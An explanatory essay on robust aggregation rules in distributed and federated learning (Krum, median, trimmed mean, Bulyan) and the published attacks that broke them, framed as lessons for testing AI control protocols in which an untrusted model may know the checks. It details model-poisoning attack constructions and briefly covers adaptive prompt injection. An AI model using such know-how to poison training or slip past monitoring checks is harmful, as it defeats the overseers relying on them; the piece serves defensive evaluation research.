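# Broken robust-aggregation defenses and what they imply for testing AI control protocols

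## Distributed learning, malicious workers and control protocols

In distributed learning, many machines train a single machine-learning model together. Each machine, or worker, uses its own share of the data to compute an update to the model and sends it to a central server, which combines the updates and adjusts the model. This makes very large training jobs possible and lets hospitals, banks or phone owners train a model together without handing over their data. It also gives every worker some influence over the finished model, and a worker that has faulty software or is controlled by an attacker can send the server anything.

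Since 2017, researchers have designed robust aggregation rules, which are formulas for combining workers' proposals that should give a usable result even when some workers are malicious. Several of these rules came with mathematical proofs and good test results, but other researchers then defeated them with attacks tailored to their formulas. Developers of AI systems now face a related problem when they surround a model they do not fully trust with checks, because the model may have information about those checks.

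### One round of training

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, a list of *d* numbers. The number *d* is the model's dimension, and in large models it is in the billions. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient is a list of *d* slopes, one for each parameter, each measuring how steeply the loss changes as that parameter alone increases. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

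Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard round with one server and *n* workers:

1. The server sends the current parameters, xₜ, to all the workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a random sample of data, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample and returns it as its update, Vᵢ.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, which turns the *n* updates into one, and takes a step: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ). Here γₜ is a small positive number, the step size.

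The next round starts from xₜ₊₁. In ordinary systems F is the mean: add the updates and divide by *n*.

Honest updates differ because the workers draw different samples. Suppose four workers report 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for the same parameter. The mean of these values is 1.0, and their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) is about 0.14. Averaging is popular because it reduces this noise. The mean of *n* independent updates has a standard deviation √n times smaller than a single update's, so averaging the updates of a hundred honest workers cuts the noise tenfold.

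In high dimensions, even honest updates can lie far from the true gradient. If they have a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates, a typical honest update is about √d · σ away. With σ = 0.01 and a million parameters, that distance is 10, although no single coordinate looks unusual. An attacker can therefore send an update that is far from the true gradient but no farther than honest updates are.

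The theory measures the quality of the server's aggregated update by its inner product with the true gradient. To compute an inner product, one multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. The inner product is positive when the two directions are less than a right angle apart. A small enough step then lowers the loss, whereas it raises the loss if the inner product is negative.

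### Federated learning

In federated learning the workers keep their raw data and send only updates. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to 2016 and distinguishes two settings. In the cross-silo setting the workers are organizations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them, and nearly all are always available. In the cross-device setting the workers are phones and other devices, up to ten billion of them, and the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training one cross-device model takes about 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known cross-device case, and *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) still counts the most prominent production systems as cross-device.

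A phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server has no lasting identifier for it, so a defense that judges workers by their past behavior has little history to use. Cross-silo systems do not have this difficulty. In both settings the data are heterogeneous, since people type differently and hospitals treat different patients, so honest updates differ by more than sampling noise.

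Federated workers also often do more than compute one gradient. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes both the simpler method and federated averaging, in which a worker trains the model on its own data for a while and sends back the new parameters minus the old ones. The server then adds the aggregated difference to the model instead of subtracting an aggregated gradient, but the aggregation problem is the same.

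Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the server cannot tell whether a worker computed its update correctly on real data. Moving the data and repeating the computation would defeat the purpose of distributing the work, and in federated learning the server does not have the data.

### Why averaging fails

Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single malicious worker can force a server that averages to adopt any update whatsoever. The proof takes two lines and covers every rule that adds up the updates with fixed, non-zero weights:

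F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ.

Let U be the result that the attacker wants, and let worker *n* be the malicious one. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and F = U. For the plain mean, every weight is 1/*n*, so the malicious worker sends *n*U minus the sum of the honest updates.

In an example with five workers and a two-parameter model, the four honest workers send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0), whose mean is (1, 2). The attacker wants the server to step in exactly the opposite direction, so it chooses U = (−1, −2). The honest updates sum to (4, 8), so the malicious worker sends 5 · (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18), which makes the mean of all five updates (−1, −2). The inner product of this mean with the honest mean is −1 − 4 = −5, and the step makes the model worse.

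Changing the weights does not help, because the proof covers all nonzero weights. The server could give the malicious worker a weight of zero only if it knew which worker that was. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) observes that averaging a random selection of the updates also fails if the attacker can see the random draw. The median does help in the example. If the server sorts the five values for each parameter and takes the middle one, it gets (1.0, 2.0), as though the attacker were absent. The defenders built on non-linear rules such as the median and Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues that picks the one update closest to its neighbors.

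A crude limit on size would catch an update of (−9, −18) among values near (1, 2), but averaging is also vulnerable to subtler interference. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 workers. They relabeled the training data on two of the workers (5 percent) so that every 0 became a 9, every 1 an 8 and so on. These two workers computed their gradients normally, and their updates had moderate values. With plain averaging, the undefended baseline, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent. It was 87.2 percent with the median and 86.9 percent with the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging.

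### What the defenders assumed about the attacker

A threat model describes the attacks a defense should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defenses of image classifiers and similar systems, divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Research on robust aggregation nearly always assumes the same capabilities. Of *n* workers, *f* are malicious, usually fewer than half, and they can collude and send any updates they like. Researchers call them Byzantine workers, after an allegory by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about army generals with traitors among them. The limit is one half because a malicious majority could imitate a whole population of honest workers with different data, and the server would have no reason, from the updates alone, to prefer the real honest workers.

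An attacker may want the model to do badly on all inputs (an untargeted attack) or only on particular ones (a targeted attack). One way to carry out a targeted attack is to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Defenses have assumed a well-informed attacker from the start. Blanchard and colleagues give the malicious workers "full knowledge of the system", including the aggregation rule and the honest workers' updates. Chen and colleagues assume the most, with an attacker who knows the data on every machine, the programs that the workers and server run, and even the random bits that the server generates. The attacker can also take over a different set of machines in each round. Yin and colleagues allow for complete knowledge of the system and the learning algorithms. The assumption is still standard. Two recent defense proposals, *ProDiGy* (2025)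 and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), both make it, and Khan and colleagues say that assuming knowledge of the aggregation rule is in line with most defenses.

Assuming an all-knowing attacker is sound as a basis for a proof, because a guarantee against that attacker also covers every weaker one. One can object that no real attacker knows this much, since a hijacked phone does not see what other phones send. How many workers an attacker could realistically control is a separate dispute. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the threat model that the defense's designers stated. In the cases that follow, an attack computed from the aggregation rule and the honest updates meets that condition, because the designers stated that the attacker could know both.

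Their experiments often tested weaker attackers than their proofs covered. The attack that Yin and colleagues tested was much weaker than the one in their proofs. Its two bad workers follow the training procedure faithfully on relabeled digits, without coordinating or using the aggregation rule or the honest updates. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) treats such data poisoning as a separate, more restricted threat model and finds that it harms a model's performance on new data less than malicious updates can.

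### Static and adaptive attacks

An attack of this kind is static, meaning that the tester fixes it in advance without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defense. The forged update in the averaging proof is adaptive because the attacker calculates it from the server's weights and the honest updates. An attacker can also adapt without a formula. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which concerns instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads, the adaptive attacker sees only how the defended system responds and uses those responses to revise the hidden instruction. Defenses that had let few of the static attacks through let the adaptive ones through up to 50 percent of the time.

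The gap also appears in quite different fields. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defenses against attackers who try to find out whether particular data was used in training. Attackers receive a score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Removing selected tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, seemed to work because it lowered a naive attacker's score to 0.548. Attackers who took the removal into account brought the score back up to 0.694.

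The advice to assume an informed attacker is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine-learning defenses. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a random number drawn afresh each time, but only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, which rules out keeping the method itself secret. Chen and colleagues hold their defense to a stricter standard than Kerckhoffs's, because they expose even the server's random bits.

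Carlini and colleagues conclude that a defense must resist static attacks, but that this resistance is weak evidence of robustness, because existing attacks were tuned to existing defenses and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons. A defense is robust only if no attack within the threat model works, and no finite list of failed attacks can establish that. Short of a proof, the best a tester can do is try in earnest to break the defense, which is awkward for designers who have usually just spent months making it work.

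### Control protocols and the question for the cases

A control protocol is a fixed procedure of checks and restrictions meant to keep an AI model from causing harm even if the model tries to. A simple protocol might use a weaker, trusted model to score every action that a stronger, untrusted model proposes, then block the actions with the worst scores and send the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. To measure how well a protocol works, developers use a red team, which consists of people or models assigned to attack it. The red team plays the untrusted model and looks for harmful behavior that doesn't set off the checks. The developers then compare how often the same attacks succeed with and without the checks.

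A model under such a protocol may have read a description of it, or may work out the rules from what gets blocked. Assuming that the attacker knows the defense, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, is then both prudent and likely to be accurate. If the red team finds no successful attack, the developers have to decide whether the protocol is sound or the red team missed something. The designers of robust aggregation rules had to make the same judgment about their own tests. Because the later attacks on those rules are public, we can ask which tests would have exposed the failures beforehand, and how much the proofs protected against an attacker who had read them.

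## Krum and the median: true guarantees that did not protect training

Krum and the coordinate-wise median are among the earliest robust aggregation rules. The theorems that came with them are still correct, but by 2019 researchers had defeated both rules. The attacks worked partly because the theorems covered the wrong quantity, and partly because the theorems assumed a condition that real training runs rarely meet.

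### How Krum chooses an update

Blanchard and colleagues rejected two simpler rules before settling on Krum. One returns the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It tolerates one malicious worker, but two working together can defeat it. The first worker sends an update far out in some direction, which pulls the mean of all the updates that way, and the second sends that mean. No point has a smaller total squared distance to a set of updates than their mean, so the server picks the second worker's update.

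The other rule examines every possible group of n − f updates and uses the most tightly clustered one. It is harder to attack, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of workers. With 57 workers, 27 of them malicious, there are about 1.4 · 10¹⁶ groups. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculate in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for a single round.

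Krum is a compromise between the two. It scores each update by its nearest neighbors only, so that a few remote updates cannot drag the result toward them:

1. For each update Vᵢ, the server computes the squared distance to every other update by adding up the squared differences over all *d* coordinates.
2. It keeps the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances and adds them up. The total is the score of Vᵢ.
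3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

The rule requires n > 2f + 2. In the earlier example, four honest workers sent (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0), and the fifth, malicious worker sent (−9, −18). With n = 5 and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbors. The two updates at (1.0, 2.0) score 0.08 each, the other two honest updates score 0.16 each, and the malicious one scores about 996, so Krum returns (1.0, 2.0).

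Federated learning software such as Flower still offers Krum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*). According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners prefer MultiKrum, a variant that averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether MultiKrum is provably robust, and Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that it is.

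### What the theorem guarantees

Let g be the true gradient, ‖g‖ its length, and σ the standard deviation of an honest update on each coordinate. The noise in an honest update then has a typical length of √d · σ. Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee under the condition

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where η is a factor that depends only on the number of workers and the number of malicious ones:

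η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

If the condition holds, Krum's expected output lies within η · √d · σ of the true gradient g, whatever the malicious workers send. This distance is less than the length of g, so the angle between the expected output and g is less than 90 degrees and their inner product is positive, as a step toward lower loss requires. The theorem also limits how widely the output can fluctuate.

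Krum may well pick a malicious update, and the proof allows for that. To be selected, a malicious update needs a score no higher than any honest update's. Each honest update has f + 1 other updates outside its neighborhood, and at most f of those are malicious, so at least one of them is honest and lies farther away than every neighbor. Distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest scores, which in turn limit how far a selected malicious update can lie from the gradient.

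The condition is very strict. The factor η is about 4 for five workers with one malicious, 59 for 25 workers with 11 malicious, and 209 for 57 workers with 27 malicious. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise has a length of 10, so with 11 malicious workers out of 25, the theorem applies only while the gradient is longer than about 586. Honest workers can reduce their noise by computing each update on more examples, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many.

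Blanchard and colleagues derive a second theorem from this result, on convergence. The gradient tends to zero if the condition holds throughout training, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the loss function is well-behaved. But they warn that the gradient is small near a minimum while the noise remains, and that where the gradient falls below the threshold, "the Byzantine workers may take advantage of the noise". They therefore interpret the theorem as a guarantee that training reaches an almost flat region of the loss.

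### A large shift on one coordinate

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, who had helped design Krum, published the earlier of the two attacks with Rouault. It exploits the fact that the distance between two updates adds up their differences over all coordinates without showing how those differences are distributed. Two updates that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ enormously in one.

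In the example with a million parameters, two honest updates typically differ by about 0.014 on each coordinate, because each contains an error of about 0.01. The squared differences add up to 200 over all coordinates, so the updates lie about 14 apart. The attacker starts from the mean of the honest updates, which has little noise of its own and so lies only about 10 from each of them, a squared distance of 100. Adding 10 to a single coordinate raises the squared distance to about 200. The forged update is then about as far from the honest updates as they are from each other, although it is off by a thousand standard deviations on the chosen coordinate.

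This room for manipulation grows with the square root of the dimension, and Krum leaves more of it than the distances alone suggest, because the malicious workers can all send the same update and so have neighbors at distance zero. With 27 malicious workers out of 57, each score covers 28 neighbors. For a malicious update, 26 of those neighbors are identical copies and only two are honest. An honest update has 28 honest neighbors at a squared distance of about 200 each, so its score is about 5,600. The malicious score stays below that until the shift reaches about 52.

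In each round the attacker waits for the honest updates, computes their mean, estimates the largest shift that the rule will still accept, and sends the shifted mean from every malicious worker. An attacker who knows the rule but cannot see the honest updates can replace their mean with a good gradient estimate from its own data. This weakens the objection that only an all-knowing attacker could threaten these defenses. Changing the definition of distance does not stop the attack either. If the rule measures distance by the largest difference on any coordinate, the attacker can shift every coordinate at once.

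El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. On MNIST they trained a network of about 80,000 parameters with 30 honest and 27 malicious workers, and stopped the attack after 50 rounds. The model trained with Krum was still ineffective 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10 they used a network of a million parameters, 21 honest and 18 malicious workers, and an attack that lasted all 1,000 rounds. Krum's final accuracy was down 33 percent. A related rule, which returns the update with the smallest sum of distances to the others, produced no useful model. The rule that searches for the tightest group, run with only 11 workers and larger batches of data, kept its accuracy in both tests, but it also failed on CIFAR-10 when the researchers raised the initial step size from 0.1 to 0.5.

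They also reduced the malicious share to 9 workers out of 39. On MNIST, Krum still failed with an initial step size of 1. With a step size of 0.2, it withstood the attack but learned very slowly. The paper's claim that a single malicious worker is enough is based on geometry; in these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the workers were malicious.

A direction guarantee would not have stopped this attack, because a positive inner product with the true gradient ensures a lower loss only if the step is small enough. Suppose that the true gradient has a million entries of 0.02, which gives it a length of 20. Shifting one entry by −10 lowers the inner product only from 400 to 399.8, and the forged update is at an angle of about 27 degrees to the true gradient. At a step size of 1, however, the attacked parameter moves by about 10 in a single round while every other parameter moves by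 0.02, and the model ends up in a region that ordinary training rarely reaches.

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "we do not contradict the proof of convergence of these rules". Convergence means that the gradient becomes small, but a neural network's loss has many flat regions, and some of them correspond to useless models. A guarantee that protects training would also have to limit how far the aggregated update can stray on each coordinate. Bulyan, the rule the paper proposes as a repair, adds such a limit.

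### A small distance in the wrong direction

The coordinate-wise median blocks the single-coordinate attack by construction. As long as fewer than half of the workers are malicious, the median on each coordinate lies between the smallest and largest honest values. A shift of 10 on one coordinate only puts the malicious workers at the end of that coordinate's list. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) attacked both the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

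Yin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the median and the true gradient. Such bounds can be weak for large models. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) derives one that grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and describes this as a known limitation of rules that treat each coordinate separately. Xie and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a vector can be close to the gradient and still point the other way if the gradient is short enough.

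They give an example with one parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. An honest worker sent this value, and it is only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it has the wrong sign, so the server changes the parameter in the direction that raises the loss.

Their theorem on the median generalizes the example to the worst case, in which there is one fewer malicious worker than honest workers (n = 2f + 1). If the malicious workers all send values below the smallest honest value, the median is that smallest honest value. On average, the smallest of the n − f honest values is at least σ / √(n − f − 1) below the true gradient's entry. If the entry is positive but smaller than this gap, the expected median is negative. For a negative entry, the attacker sends large positive values instead.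 If all the gradient's entries are this small in magnitude, the inner product of the expected median with the gradient is negative, and the model gets worse on average.

With 12 malicious workers out of 25, the theorem covers entries smaller than 0.29 standard deviations. That threshold holds for every noise distribution, and for common ones the median fails even when the entries are much larger. If the noise follows a bell curve, the smallest of 13 honest values is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. In the example with a million parameters, the median can then point uphill whenever the gradient's entries are all smaller than 0.017. Such a gradient can have a length of up to 17, well above the noise length of 10.

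### Why Krum falls to a smaller lie

Krum never selects an update far from the others, so extreme values are useless against it. Xie and colleagues therefore have every malicious worker send the same small vector, −ε · v̄, where v̄ is the mean of the honest updates and ε is a positive number chosen by the attacker. This vector points directly opposite to v̄ but is short enough to lie near the honest updates.

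They again prove the result for the largest number of malicious workers that the rule permits (n = 2f + 3). Each score then covers f + 1 neighbors. A malicious update has f − 1 copies of itself at distance zero, so only two terms of its score are above zero, however many workers there are. All f + 1 terms of an honest update's score are above zero, because honest updates differ from one another and from the malicious ones. As the number of workers grows, the honest scores must eventually exceed the malicious score. If no honest update lies farther from v̄ than the length of v̄, and any two honest updates are at least ε times that length apart, the malicious update wins whenever

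n − f > 2(ε + 2)² / ε² + 2.

For ε = 1 this means at least 21 honest workers against 18 malicious ones.

In a one-parameter example from the paper, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three malicious workers send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbors, then returns the value with the lowest score. The nearest neighbors of each malicious value are the other two malicious values and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304 because three of its four nearest neighbors are malicious, so Krum returns −0.1.

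This result and Krum's own theorem are compatible because they apply to different amounts of noise. With 39 workers and ε = 1, the attack theorem requires honest updates to differ from each other by at least the length of their mean, while Krum's theorem requires the gradient to be at least about 117 times as long as the noise.

Both attacks become easier as training succeeds. Near a minimum, the true gradient approaches zero, but the noise in honest workers' gradients does not, because they still draw different samples. The median's entries eventually become small enough for the attacker to control their sign. Krum's condition fails for the same reason, and Xie and colleagues note that it is less likely to hold the better training converges. Blanchard and colleagues had already warned about this region, but treated it as where training would settle.

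### The experiments with 25 workers

Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each computing its update on 50 images per round, and repeated every run ten times. They let training make some progress before the attack began. They used 12 malicious workers against the median and 11 against Krum. In both cases these workers sent −ε · v̄, and the researchers varied ε.

The median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. It withstood ε = −10, where the malicious updates are ten times too long but point in the right direction. At ε = 0, training stopped making progress even though the malicious workers sent only zeros, which are not suspicious values. This happened because, with 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero on every coordinate where the 13 honest workers' values differ in sign.

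Krum showed the opposite pattern, failing at small ε and at ε = 1 but withstanding large values. With 14 honest workers, the theorem's proof that the attack succeeds covers only ε above about 1.4, so the experiment showed Krum to be weaker than the theorem established.

The researchers compared these results with runs of averaging, the median and Krum without an attack. They did not compare them with the undefended baseline, averaging under the same attack, but the direction of its update is easy to calculate. If 14 honest updates average v̄ and 11 malicious ones each equal −ε · v̄, the mean of all 25 is (14 − 11ε)/25 times v̄.

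| ε | Plain average of the 25 updates | Krum in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 · v̄ | fails |
| 0.5 | 0.34 · v̄ | fails |
| 1 | 0.12 · v̄ | fails |
| 10 | −3.84 · v̄ | withstands the attack |

Plain averaging would have kept training moving in the right direction, only more slowly, under the slightly falsified updates that defeated Krum. The attack works because Krum discards 24 of the 25 updates and bases the whole step on the one it selects. Averaging is still the worse choice overall, since a malicious worker that knows the rule can send a larger false update. Switching to Krum removes that weakness but adds another, which a test that uses only attacks designed to break averaging cannot detect.

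The earlier tests had this limitation. Blanchard and colleagues tested an all-knowing attacker that sends the opposite of the gradient, scaled to a large length, which Krum discards because it is far from the other updates. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) used a more extreme version, in which 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of the honest updates multiplied by 10²⁰, and MultiKrum performed nearly as well as the best rule in that test. An effective attack on the median puts all the malicious values on one side of the honest ones, but Xie and colleagues suspect that the relabeled digits in Yin and colleagues' experiment produced values on both sides, where they largely cancel out.

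### What was proved and what training needed

Xie and colleagues describe the gap much as El Mhamdi and colleagues do. They "do not argue that the theoretical guarantees in the previous work are wrong", but say that a bounded distance from the gradient is not enough. They propose calling a rule tolerant only if the inner product of its expected output and the true gradient is never negative.

This diagnosis fits the median, whose guarantee concerned distance, better than it fits Krum. Blanchard and colleagues had already required a strictly positive inner product, and they proved that Krum meets this requirement, but only when the gradient is much larger than the noise. Krum lacked a guarantee that covered the amounts of noise found in practice.

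The proposed definition is also too weak. A rule that always returns zero satisfies it, because an inner product of zero is not negative, but such a rule never trains anything. The median comes close to behaving this way when it receives a stream of zeros. A useful guarantee has to require progress, as Blanchard and colleagues' definition does.

In another respect, the definition requires more than any rule can achieve. Suppose 11 of 25 workers are malicious and, on one coordinate, 14 workers send −0.1 and 11 send 0.9. The 14 may be the honest ones, with a mean of −0.1. Or the honest workers may be the 11 and three of the 14, with a mean of about 0.69, while the other 11 are malicious and copy the low value. The server receives the same list in both cases, so it cannot choose a direction that is right in both. Bareilles and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, every rule's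 error is at least a fixed multiple of the spread among the honest updates. If the gradient is small compared with that spread, no rule applied to a single round can guarantee the right direction. A sound theorem must therefore include a condition on the noise, and its usefulness depends on whether training meets that condition.

Experimenters can measure the noise in honest workers' gradients because they know which workers are honest. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, did so for the first 100 steps of a training run. For 18 workers with 5 malicious, MultiKrum's condition requires the noise to be no more than about 8 percent of the gradient's length. The measured noise was more than MultiKrum could tolerate at every batch size they tried, up to 256 examples per worker. They compare the aggregation rules to a vote. If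 the honest majority's updates look like random noise, the majority agrees on nothing and the malicious minority decides the outcome. They note that they checked only one academic model and dataset.

A few months later, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) reported a larger set of measurements, which tracked the conditions for Krum and the median throughout training on MNIST with 51 workers and on CIFAR-10 with 25. In 394 of 400 runs under attack, the honest updates never met Krum's condition. In the other six, neither rule's condition held for more than 4 of 3,000 steps. The variance of the honest updates was often at least ten times too large. Blanchard and colleagues had expected this danger near the end of training, but it was present from the beginning.

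## Trimmed mean and Bulyan: attacks that look like normal variation

Krum compares whole updates, so an attacker could hide a huge error in a single coordinate. Trimmed mean and Bulyan treat every coordinate separately, and a value far outside the honest range has little influence on either. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, defeated both rules with values well inside that range.

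### Trimmed mean

For each parameter, the server sorts the *n* values, discards the *f* largest and the *f* smallest, and averages the remaining *n* − 2*f*. In the earlier example, the five values for the first parameter are −9, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The server drops −9 and 1.2 and gets about 0.93. For the second parameter it gets about 1.93. These results are slightly below the honest mean of (1, 2) because the rule discarded the highest honest value along with the malicious one.

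Two variants keep the values nearest the median instead of cutting both ends equally. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* keeps the nearest n − f, which gives exactly 1.0 for the first parameter in the example. El Mhamdi and colleagues keep only the nearest n − 2f. Baruch and colleagues found that their attack affects all three versions similarly, and they report results for the n − 2f version.

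Yin and colleagues proved that trimmed mean comes close to the best that any rule can do. Suppose that each of *n* workers computes its gradient on N examples and that a share α of the workers is malicious. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with one minimum, the error in the trained parameters is of the order

α/√N + 1/√(nN),

and no algorithm can improve on this except by constant or logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary noise that remains after averaging over all the data. The first is the attacker's contribution. Since one worker's noise also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the attacker's term amounts to the malicious share multiplied by the honest spread. Some error of this size is unavoidable, and the theorem does not settle how much it harms the accuracy of a neural network.

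### How Bulyan repaired Krum

El Mhamdi and colleagues named Bulyan after a Byzantine general who betrayed his empire. The rule combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean:

1. The server applies Krum to all the updates and moves the winner into a selection.
2. It repeats this with the updates that are left until the selection holds n − 2f of them.
3. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

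With 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, the server selects 27 updates and then averages the three values closest to the median on each coordinate. Even if all 12 malicious updates are selected, the other 15 are honest, so the median on every coordinate lies between honest values. A malicious value can enter the average only if it is at least as close to the median as 13 of the 15 honest values, which rules out a huge shift on one coordinate.

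El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output differs from any honest worker's value by an amount on the order of σ, the standard deviation of honest workers' values on one coordinate. In the example with a million parameters and σ = 0.01, Krum let an attacker shift one parameter by 10 or more, while Bulyan limits the shift to roughly 0.01.

In return, Bulyan tolerates fewer malicious workers than Krum. Its last step discards 2f of the n − 2f selected values and must leave at least three, so *n* must be at least 4f + 3, and malicious workers must make up less than a quarter of the total. With 51 workers, Krum tolerates 24 malicious ones and Bulyan tolerates 12. Bulyan adds only modest computation because the server can reuse the distances between updates each time it applies Krum. With no attack, Bulyan learned nearly as fast as averaging once each worker used about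 24 images per round on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10.

The main experiments tested Bulyan against the single-coordinate shift it was designed to stop. With 30 honest and 9 malicious workers, it matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates. But Bulyan's guarantee permits an error of about σ on every coordinate at once. If σ is 0.01, errors of that size on a million coordinates add up to a vector of length 10, which is also the length of the total noise in an honest update.

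### A small shift on every coordinate

According to Baruch and colleagues, earlier attacks and defenses all took for granted that an attacker has to change some parameters a lot to do damage. Their own attack changes every parameter a little:

1. The malicious workers compute ordinary updates on their own data.
2. For each coordinate *j*, they calculate the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of these updates.
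3. They all send μⱼ + z · σⱼ on every coordinate, with the same small number *z*.

The attacker chooses the largest *z* that still makes the malicious value the median. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest values farther out than its own. In descending order, the list is then those two honest values, the 24 identical malicious values and the other 24 honest values, so the median is malicious.

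The first version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) calculates *z* from the share of all 50 workers whose values need not lie beyond the malicious value, which is 48/50, or 0.96. On a bell curve, 96 percent of values lie below the point 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so *z* = 1.75. The version submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS evidently used a different fraction. A reviewer who objected to how that version wrote the maximization restates the formula with honest workers only, as (*n* − *f* − *s*)/(*n* − *f*), where *n* is the number of workers, *f* is the number of malicious workers, and *s* is the number of honest values that must lie beyond the malicious one. This gives 24/26, or about 0.923, and a *z* of about 1.43.

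The smaller number is right, because only honest values can lie beyond the malicious one. The attacker needs two of the 26 honest workers to lie beyond it, but only about 4 percent of honest values exceed 1.75 standard deviations, which is about one worker. At 1.43, the expected number is two. For normally distributed noise, the chance that at least two lie beyond 1.43 on any one coordinate is still only about 60 percent, compared with 28 percent at 1.75. When fewer than two do, the attacker loses little, because the median is still near the top of the honest values.

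The experiments used larger values of *z* than either formula gives. With 51 workers, at most 12 of them malicious, the first formula gives about 0.6 and the second about 0.36. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 for MNIST and 1 for CIFAR-10, citing the 1.75 from the example, where twice as many workers were malicious. These larger shifts still worked because a malicious value can pull a trimmed mean without being the median, as long as it isn't trimmed.

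The attacker doesn't need to see the honest workers' updates or know which aggregation rule the server uses. If all workers draw their data from the same source, the malicious workers can estimate what honest updates look like from their own. This estimate is rough, since a mean calculated from 12 workers is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues send the same forged update whatever the rule. Another NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious workers had seen the honest updates. If they had, the experiments would not support the claim that the malicious workers' own data is enough.

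### Why the rules accept the forged update

The CIFAR-10 test used z = 1 and 10 malicious workers out of 51, about 20 percent. With z = 1, the forged update in the million-parameter example is at a squared distance of about 200 from each honest update, no farther than honest updates are from one another.

Krum then adds up the distances to 39 neighbors. For a malicious update, nine of these neighbors are identical copies at distance zero and the other 30 are at distance 200, so the score is 30 · 200 = 6,000. An honest update scores 39 · 200 = 7,800. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, which is a malicious one. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly, so it selects almost all the malicious updates before any honest ones. It selects only 31 updates in total, so the malicious share rises from a fifth to nearly a third before trimming starts.

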